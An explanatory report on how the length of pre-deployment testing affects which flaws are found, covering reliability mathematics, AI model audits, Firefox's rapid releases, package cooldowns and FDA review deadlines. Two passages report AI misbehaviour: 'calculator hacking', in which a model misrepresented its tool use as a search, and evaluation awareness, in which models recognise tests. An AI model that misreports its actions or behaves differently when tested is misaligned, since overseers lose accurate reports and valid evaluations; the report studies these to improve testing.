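# Does shorter pre-deployment testing catch fewer problems?

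## What more testing time can and cannot reveal

Pre-deployment testing means looking for a product's flaws before its public release. Testers of an AI model ask it large numbers of questions, give it tasks to do on a computer, and red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail. AI companies now often give safety testers days or weeks, where some earlier models had months. The best-known case is OpenAI's cut in testing time between GPT-4 and o3. The effect of such a cut is hard to see directly because the flaws testers missed are unknown until they turn up in use, and some never do. Software engineers have studied the same problem since the 1970s, and their mathematics is a good place to start.

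### Days, hours and exposure

An evaluation window is the time between testers getting usable access to a product and the decision to release it. People usually state it in calendar days, which are easy to count but only loosely related to how much testing gets done. One tester who spends an hour a day on a model for 60 days puts in 60 tester-hours (hours of skilled work inside the window), while 20 testers working eight hours a day for seven days put in 1,120.

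Exposure, a separate measure from tester-hours, is the amount of use a product gets under observation, counted in conversations, miles driven or patients treated. Automation can increase it with very few tester-hours. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran automated checks on about 700,000 responses from one model already in use, far more than a team could read. Reliability engineers have long treated the unit of time as a choice. *Software Reliability Theory* defines reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a stated period in a stated environment, and that period can also be counted in program runs or transactions.

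Some parts of testing still take days, however much computing power is available. Someone has to investigate an odd result, write a new test for it, wait for a fix and then check the fix. Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* describes how Microsoft relaxed its severity thresholds as a shipping date approached, so that worse bugs reached customers if they were found late and were hard to fix. A short testing period can therefore leave more known flaws in a product, as well as more unknown ones.

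### The discovery curve

A flaw, in what follows, is a lasting defect in the product, and a failure is an occasion on which a flaw shows itself. A discovery curve plots the number of distinct flaws found against testing time or effort. The standard one comes from a model that Goel and Okumoto published in 1979:

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here m(t) is the expected number of distinct flaws found by time t, a is the number in the product at the start, e is the constant 2.718, and b is the detection rate, roughly the chance per unit of time that testers find any given remaining flaw. The model assumes that every remaining flaw is equally easy to find. Testers then find new flaws at a rate of b times the number left, or b(a − m), which slows as fewer flaws remain. Actual counts scatter randomly around m(t). Time can be in days, tester-hours or conversations, provided b uses the same unit. If a developer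 halves the days but doubles the number of equally good testers, the expected number of finds stays the same.

If a product has 100 flaws and a detection rate of 0.05 a day, testers find about 95 of the flaws in 60 days, 63 in 20 days and 30 in 7. Cutting the window from 60 days to 7 means testers miss about 65 more flaws. These are released with the product as potential escaped defects, faults that testing missed and that show up after release.

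Now suppose that 50 of the flaws are easy (b = 0.5) and 50 are hard (b = 0.005). The expected number of finds is the sum of two curves, one for each group, or about 63, 55 and 50. The same cut now reduces the expected finds by only 13. The table also shows the failure rate that remains after testing, assuming that testers fix every flaw they find and that users then use the product as testers did.

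| Evaluation window | Found, 100 equal flaws | Failures a day left | Found, 50 easy and 50 hard | Failures a day left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 95 | 0.25 | 63 | 0.19 |
| 20 days | 63 | 1.8 | 55 | 0.23 |
| 7 days | 30 | 3.5 | 50 | 1.0 |

The mixed product shows that the number of flaws found in testing is a poor guide to what users will experience. Cutting testing from 60 days to 20 finds eight fewer flaws but barely changes how often the product fails. Cutting it from 20 days to 7 finds only five fewer, but the failure rate more than quadruples, because one or two easily found flaws probably remain and each shows up every other day.

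The total number of flaws found is also a poor guide to severity. If the hard flaws are the dangerous ones, the 7-day window looks much worse than a loss of 13 out of 63 would suggest, because testers find about 13 hard flaws in 60 days and fewer than two in 7. But even the 60-day window misses about 37 of the 50 hard flaws, and a 180-day window would still miss about 20.

### Why the tail is long

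Real software looks more like the mixture, with a far wider spread. The classic evidence is Edward Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM's mainframe software. Adams could estimate how often each fault struck because IBM charged customers by machine use and so knew how much use there was. Fault data rarely come with this information, as Jones (2020) notes in *What do we know about software reliability?*. About a third of the faults caused an error only once in some 5,000 years of running time, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Any one customer was very unlikely to encounter such a fault, but IBM had a great many machines running at once. *Software reliability* reports a controlled experiment in which a program was run repeatedly on independently generated inputs. The failure rates of individual errors varied so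 widely that they ruled out many of the popular models, which treat all errors as alike.

Because of this spread, the failure rate that remains after t hours of testing and repair is roughly proportional to 1/t. A flaw that causes failures at rate λ survives t hours of testing with probability e^(−λt), so its expected contribution to the later failure rate is λe^(−λt). Flaws that cause frequent failures contribute little because testers have almost certainly removed them, and very rare flaws contribute little because they seldom cause failures. The contribution is largest for flaws whose rate is 1/t, where it equals 1/(et). *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) showed that N flaws can therefore leave an expected failure rate of at most N/(et). The equal flaws in the table reach this limit at 20 days because their detection rate is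 0.05 a day, or 1/20.

That is a worst case. For the typical case, suppose that flaws are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, with as many striking between once a day and once in ten days as between once in ten days and once in a hundred, and so on. Adding up their contributions gives K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the product and the scope of the tests. In *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball used mathematics from thermodynamics to argue that large systems settle into this pattern over a wide range of testing times, and found that it agreed well with Adams's measurements. Anderson also argues, more roughly, that after a million hours of testing, testers should have found the bugs that strike more often than once in a million hours, and reliability should have grown in proportion to the effort.

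If the failure rate after t days of testing is K/t, a product tested for 7 days instead of 60 fails nearly nine times as often. The number of flaws found grows only with the logarithm of testing time, so each doubling of the testing period adds the same number. With K = 10, testers find about 21 fewer flaws in 7 days than in 60, however many the product had to begin with.

It is unclear how far to trust this regularity. In test data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini found diminishing returns steeper than K/t, with almost twelve times as much testing raising the estimated mean time to failure by a factor of only 3.6. They warn that this result comes from one program and one model, though they had consistently found the same law of diminishing returns elsewhere. Derek Jones, who doubts that anyone has established a general reliability model, plots the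 survival of 2,860 Linux kernel security vulnerabilities in a blog post, *Good enough reliability models*. The curve falls steeply for the first 1,000 days and then slowly for more than 16 years. That fits a mixture of flaws that are easy and hard to find, but the plot can include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

The models also mostly assume that each fix removes a flaw and adds none. Littlewood and Strigini object that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the software for a long time afterwards without trouble, so a late repair undoes some of the assurance already gained. The assumption is less reliable for retraining an AI model than for patching a few lines of code, because retraining can change behavior unrelated to the original problem.

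### What a clean result rules out

Interpreting a test that found no failures is often the more pressing problem. Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A test of 3,000 conversations with no failures is thus compatible with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

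By the same arithmetic, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has about a 3% chance of appearing in 3,000 test conversations and a 6% chance in 6,000. Doubling the test roughly doubles the chance of finding the fault but still leaves about a 94% chance of missing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs about 300,000 conversations.

One appearance of a failure in testing is enough to reveal it only if somebody recognizes it. Williams and colleagues assumed that their automated audit would reliably detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under those assumptions, a clean audit of 700,000 responses could rule out new misbehaviors more common than about one in 35,000. The rule of three would have given a limit of about one in 233,000.

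According to Littlewood and Strigini, for an observer with no prior knowledge of a system, the chance that it survives a further period t after a failure-free period t₀ is t₀/(t₀ + t). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has even odds of failing within the next 1,000. Civil aircraft are required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours, which is more than 100,000 years. As Bishop notes in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, testing can show that a failure rate is below some bound, but in practice it cannot establish a bound low enough for avionics.

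AI models have the same difficulty. According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), they often receive orders of magnitude more queries after release than in testing, which by itself is enough for tests to miss failures. Having many rare flaws makes the problem worse. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours. The system fails every 1,000 hours, yet a defender who tests it for a million hours has only about one chance in a thousand of finding the particular bug an attacker will use.

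Testers can partly get around this by scoring how close each response came to a failure, for instance by the probability that the model gives a harmful answer, and extrapolating from the near misses to the much larger volume of real use. Such forecasts can work even when the test set contains no actual failures, but *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) reports that they tend to be too low when deployment brings a rare kind of input that the test set lacks.

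### Four kinds of flaw

Whether a longer window helps depends on what it takes to find the flaw.

Some flaws appear only after enough time has passed. A 32-bit Unix system may fail when its clock overflows in 2038, and ordinary use before then won't reveal the problem. Peter Ladkin, in the same mailing-list thread as Jones, observes that testers who foresee such an event can test for it by setting the clock forward. Waiting helps with time-dependent flaws that nobody foresaw, but only if the testing period includes the event that triggers them. In AI, the most likely counterpart is harm that builds up over weeks of conversation with the same user, such as growing dependence on a chatbot. A few more weeks of testing could make a real difference here if testers use them to follow the same people.

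The flaws that need more exposure to find are the rare ones described in the previous section. More days of testing help only if they allow more trials, and a larger computing budget can allow the same number of trials in an afternoon. Even a large number of trials can miss a rare failure. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%.

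Other flaws are common enough to show up in testing but need a test that nobody has built yet. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 introduced one that the company named "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues measured it at 35 in every 100,000 responses in the later GPT-5.4. A sample of 10,000 would contain three or four cases at that rate, but nobody had been looking for them. When the researchers retrospectively applied their automated audit to simulated conversations, they found that it would have caught the behavior before GPT-5.1 came out. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common misbehavior.

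Running old tests for longer does little for flaws of this sort, and extra days help to the extent that people spend them inventing new tests. *Do System Test Cases Grow Old?* (2013) tracked how often individual software tests failed, meaning that they found a problem, as the tests aged. In one data set the average failure rate fell from 4.1% in a test's first year to 1.7%, 0.8% and 0.1% in the next three. Part of that decline presumably reflects code that was itself maturing, but maturing code cannot explain the effect of changing testers. Brady and colleagues report from their own experience that a debugging team soon reaches diminishing returns, and that when the "tested" software passes to someone else, important bugs often appear quite quickly. They conclude that different testers should work in parallel rather than one after another. For a company with little time, that finding is more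 useful than any formula for the number of days.

The remaining flaws appear only under realistic conditions. The calculations so far hold only if testing resembles use. If it doesn't, more testing adds confidence about the wrong conditions. Bishop and Bloomfield show that when people start using a program in a new way that exercises parts earlier use never touched, the effective testing time for those parts is zero.

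Testing AI models has an added complication called evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to distinguish transcripts of standard tests from real ChatGPT traffic. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations. A model that can spot tests when asked does not necessarily behave differently in them. Still, in tests of alignment (whether a model pursues what its developers intend), GPT-5.2 spontaneously reasoned that it was being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real traffic. Doubling the length of such a test would double the number of samples, but they would be just as recognizable as tests.

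Replaying real conversations through the new model, as the OpenAI team did, removes most of these cues, but replays can also be unrealistic. The team's forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, apparently mainly because the simulated environment did not match the live one.

### Why records of real products mislead

Comparing how many defects escaped long tests and short tests is badly prone to confounding. Confounding is when some other difference between the products explains the difference in outcome.

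Riskier products get longer tests, which can hide the benefit of the extra time. If a complicated product with 400 flaws is tested for 60 days and a simple one with 25 flaws for 7 days, both with the detection rate of 0.05 used earlier, about 20 flaws escape from the first and 18 from the second. The 60-day test removed 95% of the complicated product's flaws, whereas a 7-day test would have let about 280 escape. But someone who compared only the number of escaped flaws in the two products would conclude that the longer test achieved nothing or did slight harm.

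Short release cycles can also make comparisons misleading. A product that ships every few weeks has fewer changes in each version, and Anderson notes that most bugs are in new code. A quick release may therefore have few escaped defects because it changed little. A fair comparison counts escaped defects per change or over a whole year of releases.

Usage also distorts the count, because users report more of the faults in widely used products. Suppose two products each ship with 100 equal flaws, and one gets ten times as much use as the other. By the time users have reported 95 flaws in the popular product, the discovery curve predicts only 26 reports for the other, so the less used product will look far better tested. Anderson encountered a version of this problem with Windows and Linux in the early 2000s. Each had about fifty reported vulnerabilities a year, although Windows had perhaps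 10 to 20 times as many users. On the simple theory, the extra use should have exposed more bugs and made Windows 10 to 20 times more reliable. It clearly wasn't, and Anderson could only guess that the two systems differed in initial quality or in how well their users tested and reported bugs. According to Jones, most fault data sets include no measure of usage.

Counts of flaws found before release can also mislead. Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software metrics*, describe a study of two releases of a large commercial system, divided into many hundreds of modules. Almost all the faults found in pre-release testing were in modules that then showed almost none in operation, so treating a high count as a sign of bad code would have singled out the more reliable modules. The likely explanation is that some modules were tested much more thoroughly than others, but Fenton and Neil could not check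 this because the company had no record of testing effort by module.

In OpenAI's data, Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehavior varied more over the life of a single AI model than between one model and the next. They caution that the company was changing its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives, during those periods. A rise in misbehavior after a hurried release could therefore come from the hurry, a new prompt, or a change in what people were asking. The most useful comparisons are those where something unrelated to the product's risk, such as a fixed release calendar or a legal deadline, sets the length of the testing window, and where someone recorded how much each version was used.

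## Firefox's six-week releases and waiting periods for new software packages

In 2011 Mozilla cut the time between major versions of its Firefox web browser from about a year to six weeks. It wanted to compete with Google Chrome, which was taking Firefox's users. The switch is a useful test case because releases then followed a fixed calendar and because researchers can read Mozilla's crash reports, bug reports and test records. Since 2025 many other developers have done the opposite, waiting several days before they install new versions of other people's code. Records of past attacks show fairly directly how many such a delay would have caught.

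### Four channels

Up to Firefox 4, released in March 2011, major versions came out 52 weeks apart on average, with small updates about every four weeks. Khomh, Adams and colleagues (2014) explain in *Understanding the impact of rapid releases on software quality* that Mozilla ran four release channels side by side from Firefox 5 onward. Developers added new code to the Nightly channel. Every six weeks, Mozilla moved the features that were ready from Nightly to Aurora, moved the ones it wanted in the next release from Aurora to Beta, and released the finished Beta to the public. Unfinished features stayed switched off until a later transfer.

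The public therefore got a new version every six weeks, but each version spent 18 weeks in the three test channels. Even a change that a developer finished the day before a transfer spent about 12 weeks in them. Testing lasted two to three times as long as the release cycle, so reading "six-week releases" as "six weeks of testing" overstates how much Mozilla cut testing time.

Each channel was also meant to have about ten times as many users as the one before, from 100,000 on Nightly to 10 million on Beta and more than 100 million on the public version. A Mozilla quality engineer later gave Khomh and colleagues much lower figures, 25,000 for Nightly and 1.2 million for Beta. If every Beta user ran the browser daily for six weeks, that would still amount to about 50 million days of use, and a crash that strikes once in a million days would occur about 50 times. The browser sent Mozilla a report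 of each crash, a server grouped similar reports, and testers filed bugs for the most frequent groups. Thousands of automated tests also ran each time a developer submitted code. The engineer thought rapid releases would have been impossible without the test users and advised small projects to check whether they could get enough testing in a short cycle.

Mozilla also released public test versions under the old process, including 26 for Firefox 4. Under the new process, test versions moved forward on a fixed timetable, each with a smaller batch of new features. Because Mozilla shortened and reorganized its testing at the same time, the effect of the shortening is hard to isolate.

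### What happened to the bugs

Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues published the first comparison in 2012, in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* The 2014 paper adds comments from two Mozilla engineers and an analysis of code changes. Both papers compare 25 traditional versions (Firefox 3.6, Firefox 4 and their updates) with 11 rapid ones (Firefox 5 to 9 and their updates), all released between January 2010 and December 2011.

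For each version, the researchers counted the bugs people reported after release that Mozilla had linked to a crash. They divided the count by the number of days until the next version, because versions that stay current longer collect more reports. The daily rates of rapid and traditional versions did not differ significantly (p = 0.3, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time). The median number of crashes per day did not differ significantly either (p = 0.73). With only 11 rapid versions, these tests could easily miss a moderate difference.

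Crashes did come sooner after a user opened the browser. The median running time before a crash was 660 seconds in the traditional versions and 360 in the rapid ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The cause is less clear. One Mozilla engineer thought it was probably large changes made around Firefox 4, which coincided with the new schedule. The other suspected trouble with merging code, since developers were now working on about 30 separate branches at once. The measure is also hard to interpret because it covers only sessions that ended in a crash. Mozilla reduced memory use after Firefox 4, for example. If that prevented crashes that used to come after hours of browsing, the remaining crashes would come sooner on average even though users were better off.

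Mozilla also fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them. The median time to fix a post-release bug fell from 16 days to 6. Developers had fixed at least half of the reported post-release bugs in almost every traditional version, but in none of the rapid ones. The median fell partly because it leaves out unfixed bugs, and according to one of the engineers, the harder bugs now got pushed out to later releases. The crash data also end six months after Firefox 5 came out, so bugs that would take a year to fix could hardly count toward the rapid group's median.

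Before release, people reported an average of 10.7 bugs a day in the rapid versions, compared with 2.6 in the traditional ones. The medians were much closer, at 1.8 and 1.6, so a few versions must account for most of the difference. Neither measure gives evidence that testers found fewer bugs per day in the rapid versions.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that 23 of the 25 traditional versions were minor updates, released about four weeks apart, while major rapid releases were six weeks apart. Khomh and colleagues observe that the major rapid releases resembled the old minor updates in the amount of new code and the number of bugs users reported. The study therefore largely compares one series of frequent small releases with another. Only two of the traditional versions, Firefox 3.6 and Firefox 4, show what a long cycle produced.

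### Fewer testers and fewer kinds of test

Records of the testing itself show a much clearer change. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing*, by Mäntylä, Khomh and colleagues, analyzes 312,502 test runs covering Firefox 2 to Firefox 13. The runs come from Litmus, a Mozilla database where staff and volunteers recorded mostly manual tests. In a typical test, the tester visited two websites, clicked the Back and Forward buttons, and checked that the right pages appeared.

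| Tests recorded in Litmus | Traditional releases | Rapid releases |
|---|---|---|
| Different test cases used on one major version | almost 1,100 (Firefox 4) | 270 (Firefox 5), 100 (Firefox 12) |
| Different testers, all versions together | 6,010 | 105 |
| Test runs per day (median) | 51 | 127 |
| Test runs per tester per day (median) | 35 | 120 |
| Operating systems tested | 12 to 17 | 9 for most versions |

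Testers ran more tests per day but fewer in total for each version. Most rapid versions had fewer than 9,000 test runs, while most of the older major versions had between 35,000 and 50,000. Most volunteers dropped out, and Mozilla nearly doubled its team of contractors to keep up. A quality engineer told the researchers that the company had "to cut the fat" and concentrate on the areas most likely to fail. The engineer considered this narrower focus the new system's greatest strength, but said its main weakness was the loss of a large and varied community of testers, because Mozilla now often learned of problems only after release.

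In an extended version of the paper, Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues also measured how similar the tests and testers were from one release to the next, on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. The median rose from 0.77 to 0.98 for tests and from 0.11 to 0.63 for testers. For most of the rapid-release versions, testers had run 90% of the distinct test cases within a week, so later testing mainly repeated the same tests.

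The post-release bug counts show no clear sign that these changes let more bugs through. This is unexpected, given the earlier evidence that old tests become less effective and that new testers find bugs others missed. Perhaps the tests that Mozilla dropped were finding little, since about 98% of Litmus runs passed. Some of the lost coverage had also moved elsewhere. For example, the table leaves out foreign-language versions because Mozilla had switched to testing them automatically, outside Litmus. Crash reports from more than a million Beta users may also have mattered more than manual testing. The data cannot separate these explanations.

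Mäntylä and colleagues tried to work out how much of the change came from the shorter cycle. When they held cycle length and calendar date constant, rapid releases still had fewer testers and fewer different test cases per day, so the loss of variety did not come simply from having fewer days. The rise in test runs per day disappeared, which suggests that the shorter cycle alone explains that rise. Mozilla had also changed how it tested, and another company with a six-week cycle could have chosen differently.

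### What one browser can show

Although there were 36 versions, Mozilla changed its release model only once, so the many other things that changed in 2011 are possible confounders. Firefox 4 had a completely new interface and took so long that one engineer called it "a crisis time". The average number of developers who changed the code each month rose from 145 to 227. In a statistical model covering all the versions, development time and release cycle length predicted the number of bugs and crashes better than code size or complexity did, but they changed at about the same time as everything else.

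*Moving Targets* (Clark et al., 2014) avoids part of this problem by comparing Firefox's rapid releases with its extended support releases from the same period, which holds the company and the year constant. Mozilla has offered extended releases since Firefox 10. Companies can keep each one for about a year, and it gets security fixes but no new features. The rapid releases did not have a higher rate of reported vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). But each extended release began as an ordinary rapid release and went through the same channels, so the result reflects the risk of adding new features every six weeks and is little evidence about the length of testing. A low count for rapid releases may also mean that attackers and researchers had too little time to study each version before the next one replaced it.

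Evidence from other projects is inconclusive. Khomh and colleagues cite a comparison by Baysal and colleagues (2011), in which Firefox, then still on its long cycle, fixed bugs a median of 16 days faster than the rapidly released Chrome. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is in the opposite direction to Firefox's own before-and-after figures. Escrow.com cut defects by 70% after moving to two-week cycles, but it introduced many other new practices at the same time. Mäntylä and colleagues describe a study of another company by Petersen and Wohlin, who found that early and continuous testing let fewer faults slip through, although the cycles were often too short to test qualities such as performance thoroughly. For their extended paper, Mäntylä and colleagues also reviewed 24 papers from a systematic search and about as many found by other means, and concluded that there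 was little empirical evidence for the claimed benefits and drawbacks of rapid releases.

Firefox shows that a company can release much more often without an obvious rise in user-reported bugs, at least when each version contains less new code and a large group of volunteers uses it for 12 to 18 weeks before release. The Firefox example is weak evidence about what happens when a developer halves testing time but keeps its product just as large and complicated.

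### Waiting before installing

Programmers build much of today's software from packages, ready-made code that other people publish on registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A new version becomes available worldwide within seconds, and update tools soon offer it to the projects that use the package. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the security company Datadog found that 54% of JavaScript applications install at least one package within a day of its release. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can therefore get malicious code into many projects before anyone has looked at it.

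A cooldown is a setting that makes a tool ignore each new version until it has been on the registry for a certain time. The idea is several years old, but it spread after a series of attacks in 2025. William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in a blog post that November, and Willison recommended the post in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) reports that five JavaScript package managers added the feature within six months. In July 2026 GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, made a three-day wait the default in its update tool, Dependabot. GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026) explains that updates fixing known security problems are exempt because delaying them would leave users open to attack for longer.

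The people who wait don't have to test anything themselves. They rely on someone else to discover the problem in the meantime.

### How soon people catch malicious releases

The best data on how long this takes come from *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), which reconstructs 12 attacks between 2018 and 2026. In each, someone used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of existing packages, 41 versions in all. These stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours. A strict one-day wait would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining version is unknown.

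Every version with a known removal time was removed within two and a half days, so a three-day wait would have blocked as many versions as a seven-day wait, and a 14-day wait could have blocked at most one more. Counting attacks is fairer, because several versions often came from the same attack. A one-day wait would have fully blocked 10 of the 12 attacks, and a three-day wait would have blocked 11.

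AWS lists five attacks from August 2025 to May 2026, with exposure times from 30 minutes to just under a day. Eight of the ten attacks in Woodruff's blog post lasted less than a week, so a seven-day wait would not have prevented the other two. Santos-Grueiro included only attacks that used stolen credentials, and other methods may take longer to detect. Older research by the security company JFrog recommended waiting about 14 days, according to Dark Reading's *A 2-Week Prescription for Eliminating Supply Chain Threats*. For stolen credentials, at least, the newer figures suggest that most of the benefit of waiting comes on the first day and nearly all of it within three days.

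All these lists leave out undiscovered attacks and overrepresent attacks on popular packages, which attract the most attention. Popularity probably makes a large difference to how quickly an attack is found. In September 2025 an attacker took over chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The malicious versions lasted about two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. By contrast, *CHASE* (2026) describes a package that stole passwords for Amazon's cloud services and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024. It had 37,100 downloads, or fewer than 30 a day, and no practical cooldown would have helped the people who installed it.

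Accidental security flaws take far longer to discover than malicious code. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) traced vulnerabilities in npm packages from the first affected version to the public announcement and found a median of about 71 months. Critical flaws took slightly longer than the others. If announcements came at a steady rate, a seven-day wait would avoid about 0.2% of these flaws and a 14-day wait about 0.4%. Malicious code usually has to do something recognizable, such as sending passwords to a stranger, and security companies look for that. An accidental flaw can sit in a popular package for years because nobody has thought of the input that triggers it, so the number of users explains little of the gap between three hours and six years.

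A package's discovery curve therefore reflects the kind of mixture described earlier, with some flaws that are very easy to find and many that are very hard. Three days is long enough to find most of the easy ones, and extending the wait to seven or 14 days makes little difference to the rest. GitHub similarly warns that, among deliberate attacks, a cooldown does little against a backdoor that stays dormant or a compromised build system.

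Seven days is nevertheless the most popular cooldown. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had set a cooldown by the end of April 2026. Of the general delays they set, 64% were seven days. Projects may have chosen seven days less because of attack data than because of zizmor, a program that checks projects for security problems and by default flags any cooldown shorter than a week. Warnings from security checkers like zizmor prompted 43 of the 75 adoptions that had a purely security-related motive.

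A cooldown setting can also fail to cause any wait. Tanaka and colleagues excluded one project whose four-day cooldown had no effect because the project had written "default" where Dependabot expected "default-days". The waiting period can also start too early. For one type of package, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying code change, according to *package managers need to cool down*. A version written 100 days ago and published yesterday therefore passes a seven-day cooldown, although hardly anyone has used it.

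### If everyone waits

*Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait are using everyone else as unpaid testers. Someone has to install the bad version and get hacked before others are warned. If everyone waited seven days, the attack would start a week later.

The strength of this objection depends on who detects the bad version. Suppose only victims do, and each installation has the same small chance of leading someone to report it. If nine in ten users start to wait, installations happen at a tenth of the previous rate and detection takes ten times as long. Santos-Grueiro's median of 3.1 hours becomes 31 hours, still well within a three-day cooldown, so the people who wait are safe. But on average the same number of people install the bad version before it is reported, so the cooldown shifts the harm to people who don't wait without reducing it. If 99 in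 100 users wait, the median rises to about 13 days, and a seven-day cooldown no longer protects even the people who use it.

If automated scanners find the problem by reading each new version as soon as it appears, the alarm comes at the same time no matter how many people wait. In that case, each person who waits means one fewer potential victim, so it would be best if everyone waited.

Scanners clearly detect some malicious packages. AWS says that security researchers and automated scanners typically detect them within hours. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days. Each day, the scanner found about 2.5 malicious packages and raised two false alarms, few enough for a person to check them all. GitHub published more than 6,500 warnings about malicious npm packages in the year to May 2026, about 18 a day, and it seems unlikely that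 victims reported most of those packages.

But a scanner can find many malicious packages and still fail to find the most dangerous ones in time. The scanner's results do not show how many attacks it missed. Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* points out that such tools detect an attack only if they have a rule for the signs it leaves, so a new technique may go undetected until somebody notices the damage. An attacker who expects a three-day wait can also write code that does nothing for the first four days. Victims would then notice nothing during the wait, although a scanner that reads the code might still find the attack.

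The question can't be settled from the existing detection times, because nearly all of them come from a period when few people waited. About 9% of the popular projects in Tanaka and colleagues' sample had a cooldown by April 2026. GitHub's new default in July 2026 should provide a better test. Malicious versions published since then should be staying online longer than before if victims do much of the detecting, and about as long as before if scanners do most of it.

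Some older systems avoid the problem because some of their users choose to go first. In Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, a new package normally goes into a branch called "unstable" and moves to the "testing" branch after two to ten days. People who run unstable know they are getting the newest code, as Firefox's Nightly users did. Package registries have no such group, but their users wait for different lengths of time. The package manager pnpm now waits one day by default, Dependabot three, and the security company Snyk's update tool 21. As long as those settings differ, some people will usually install a new version before the most cautious users do, though few of these early users will have volunteered.

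## Drugs approved just before a review deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. Since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to decide most applications within a set time. Every application has its own deadline, whereas Mozilla changed its release schedule only once. Researchers can therefore compare drugs that the FDA approved just before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times, and check which later turned out to be dangerous.

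### What the deadlines shorten

The original targets were 12 months for a standard application and six for a priority application, which is for a drug that could significantly improve on existing treatments. The standard target later fell to 10 months. The targets aren't binding, but the agency judges its reviewers partly by the share of applications decided on time, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

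These deadlines shorten the regulator's review of the evidence, but not the trials. By the time a company applies, it has finished its human trials, which typically take five to ten years. A team of doctors, pharmacologists, statisticians and chemists then reviews the application, which can run to more than 100,000 pages. Two more months of review wouldn't expose any more patients to the drug, so reviewers still wouldn't find a side effect that no one in the trials had.

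Reviewers can, however, miss a danger that is in the data. Cohen and colleagues point out that a hurried reviewer can approve a drug that is too risky, or approve a reasonable drug with the wrong instructions, such as an unsafe dose or a label that omits a dangerous interaction with another medicine. A shorter review also doesn't necessarily involve fewer hours of work, because the fees paid for more reviewers. Since the Act changed both the number of days and the number of staff, the effect of either one is hard to isolate.

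### The pile-up before the deadline

The best-known study of these deadlines is by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They looked at when the FDA approved each new active ingredient from 1950 to 2005 and found that, after the deadlines were introduced, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. They then compared the safety of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with that of all the others, whether approved earlier or after the deadline, using only drugs submitted since January 1993.

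| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued a dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

A black-box warning is the most serious kind of warning on a US drug label. A dosage form is a version of the drug, such as a tablet or an injection. Manufacturers drop dosage forms because of poor sales as well as safety problems, so the result on dropped dosage forms, though the most precise of the three, is the least clearly about safety.

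An odds ratio of 5.5 means that the odds of withdrawal (the number of drugs withdrawn divided by the number not withdrawn) were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved just before a deadline. When withdrawals are rare, this is close to saying that they were 5.5 times as likely. The 95% interval, which covers the values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 1.3 to 28. Because it excludes 1, which would mean no difference, chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the interval is so wide that the size of the effect is very uncertain.

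The interval is wide because few approved drugs are later withdrawn for safety reasons. Suppose that 5 of 100 drugs approved near a deadline are withdrawn, compared with 2 of 200 others. The odds ratio is 5.2, with an approximate interval of 1 to 27, similar to the real one. If a wrong date in the records had put one of the five withdrawn drugs in the wrong group, correcting it would lower the odds ratio to 2.8. Studies with so few events also tend to overstate effects, since only a large estimate can reach statistical significance. Even if deadlines cause withdrawals, the estimate of 5.5 is probably too high.

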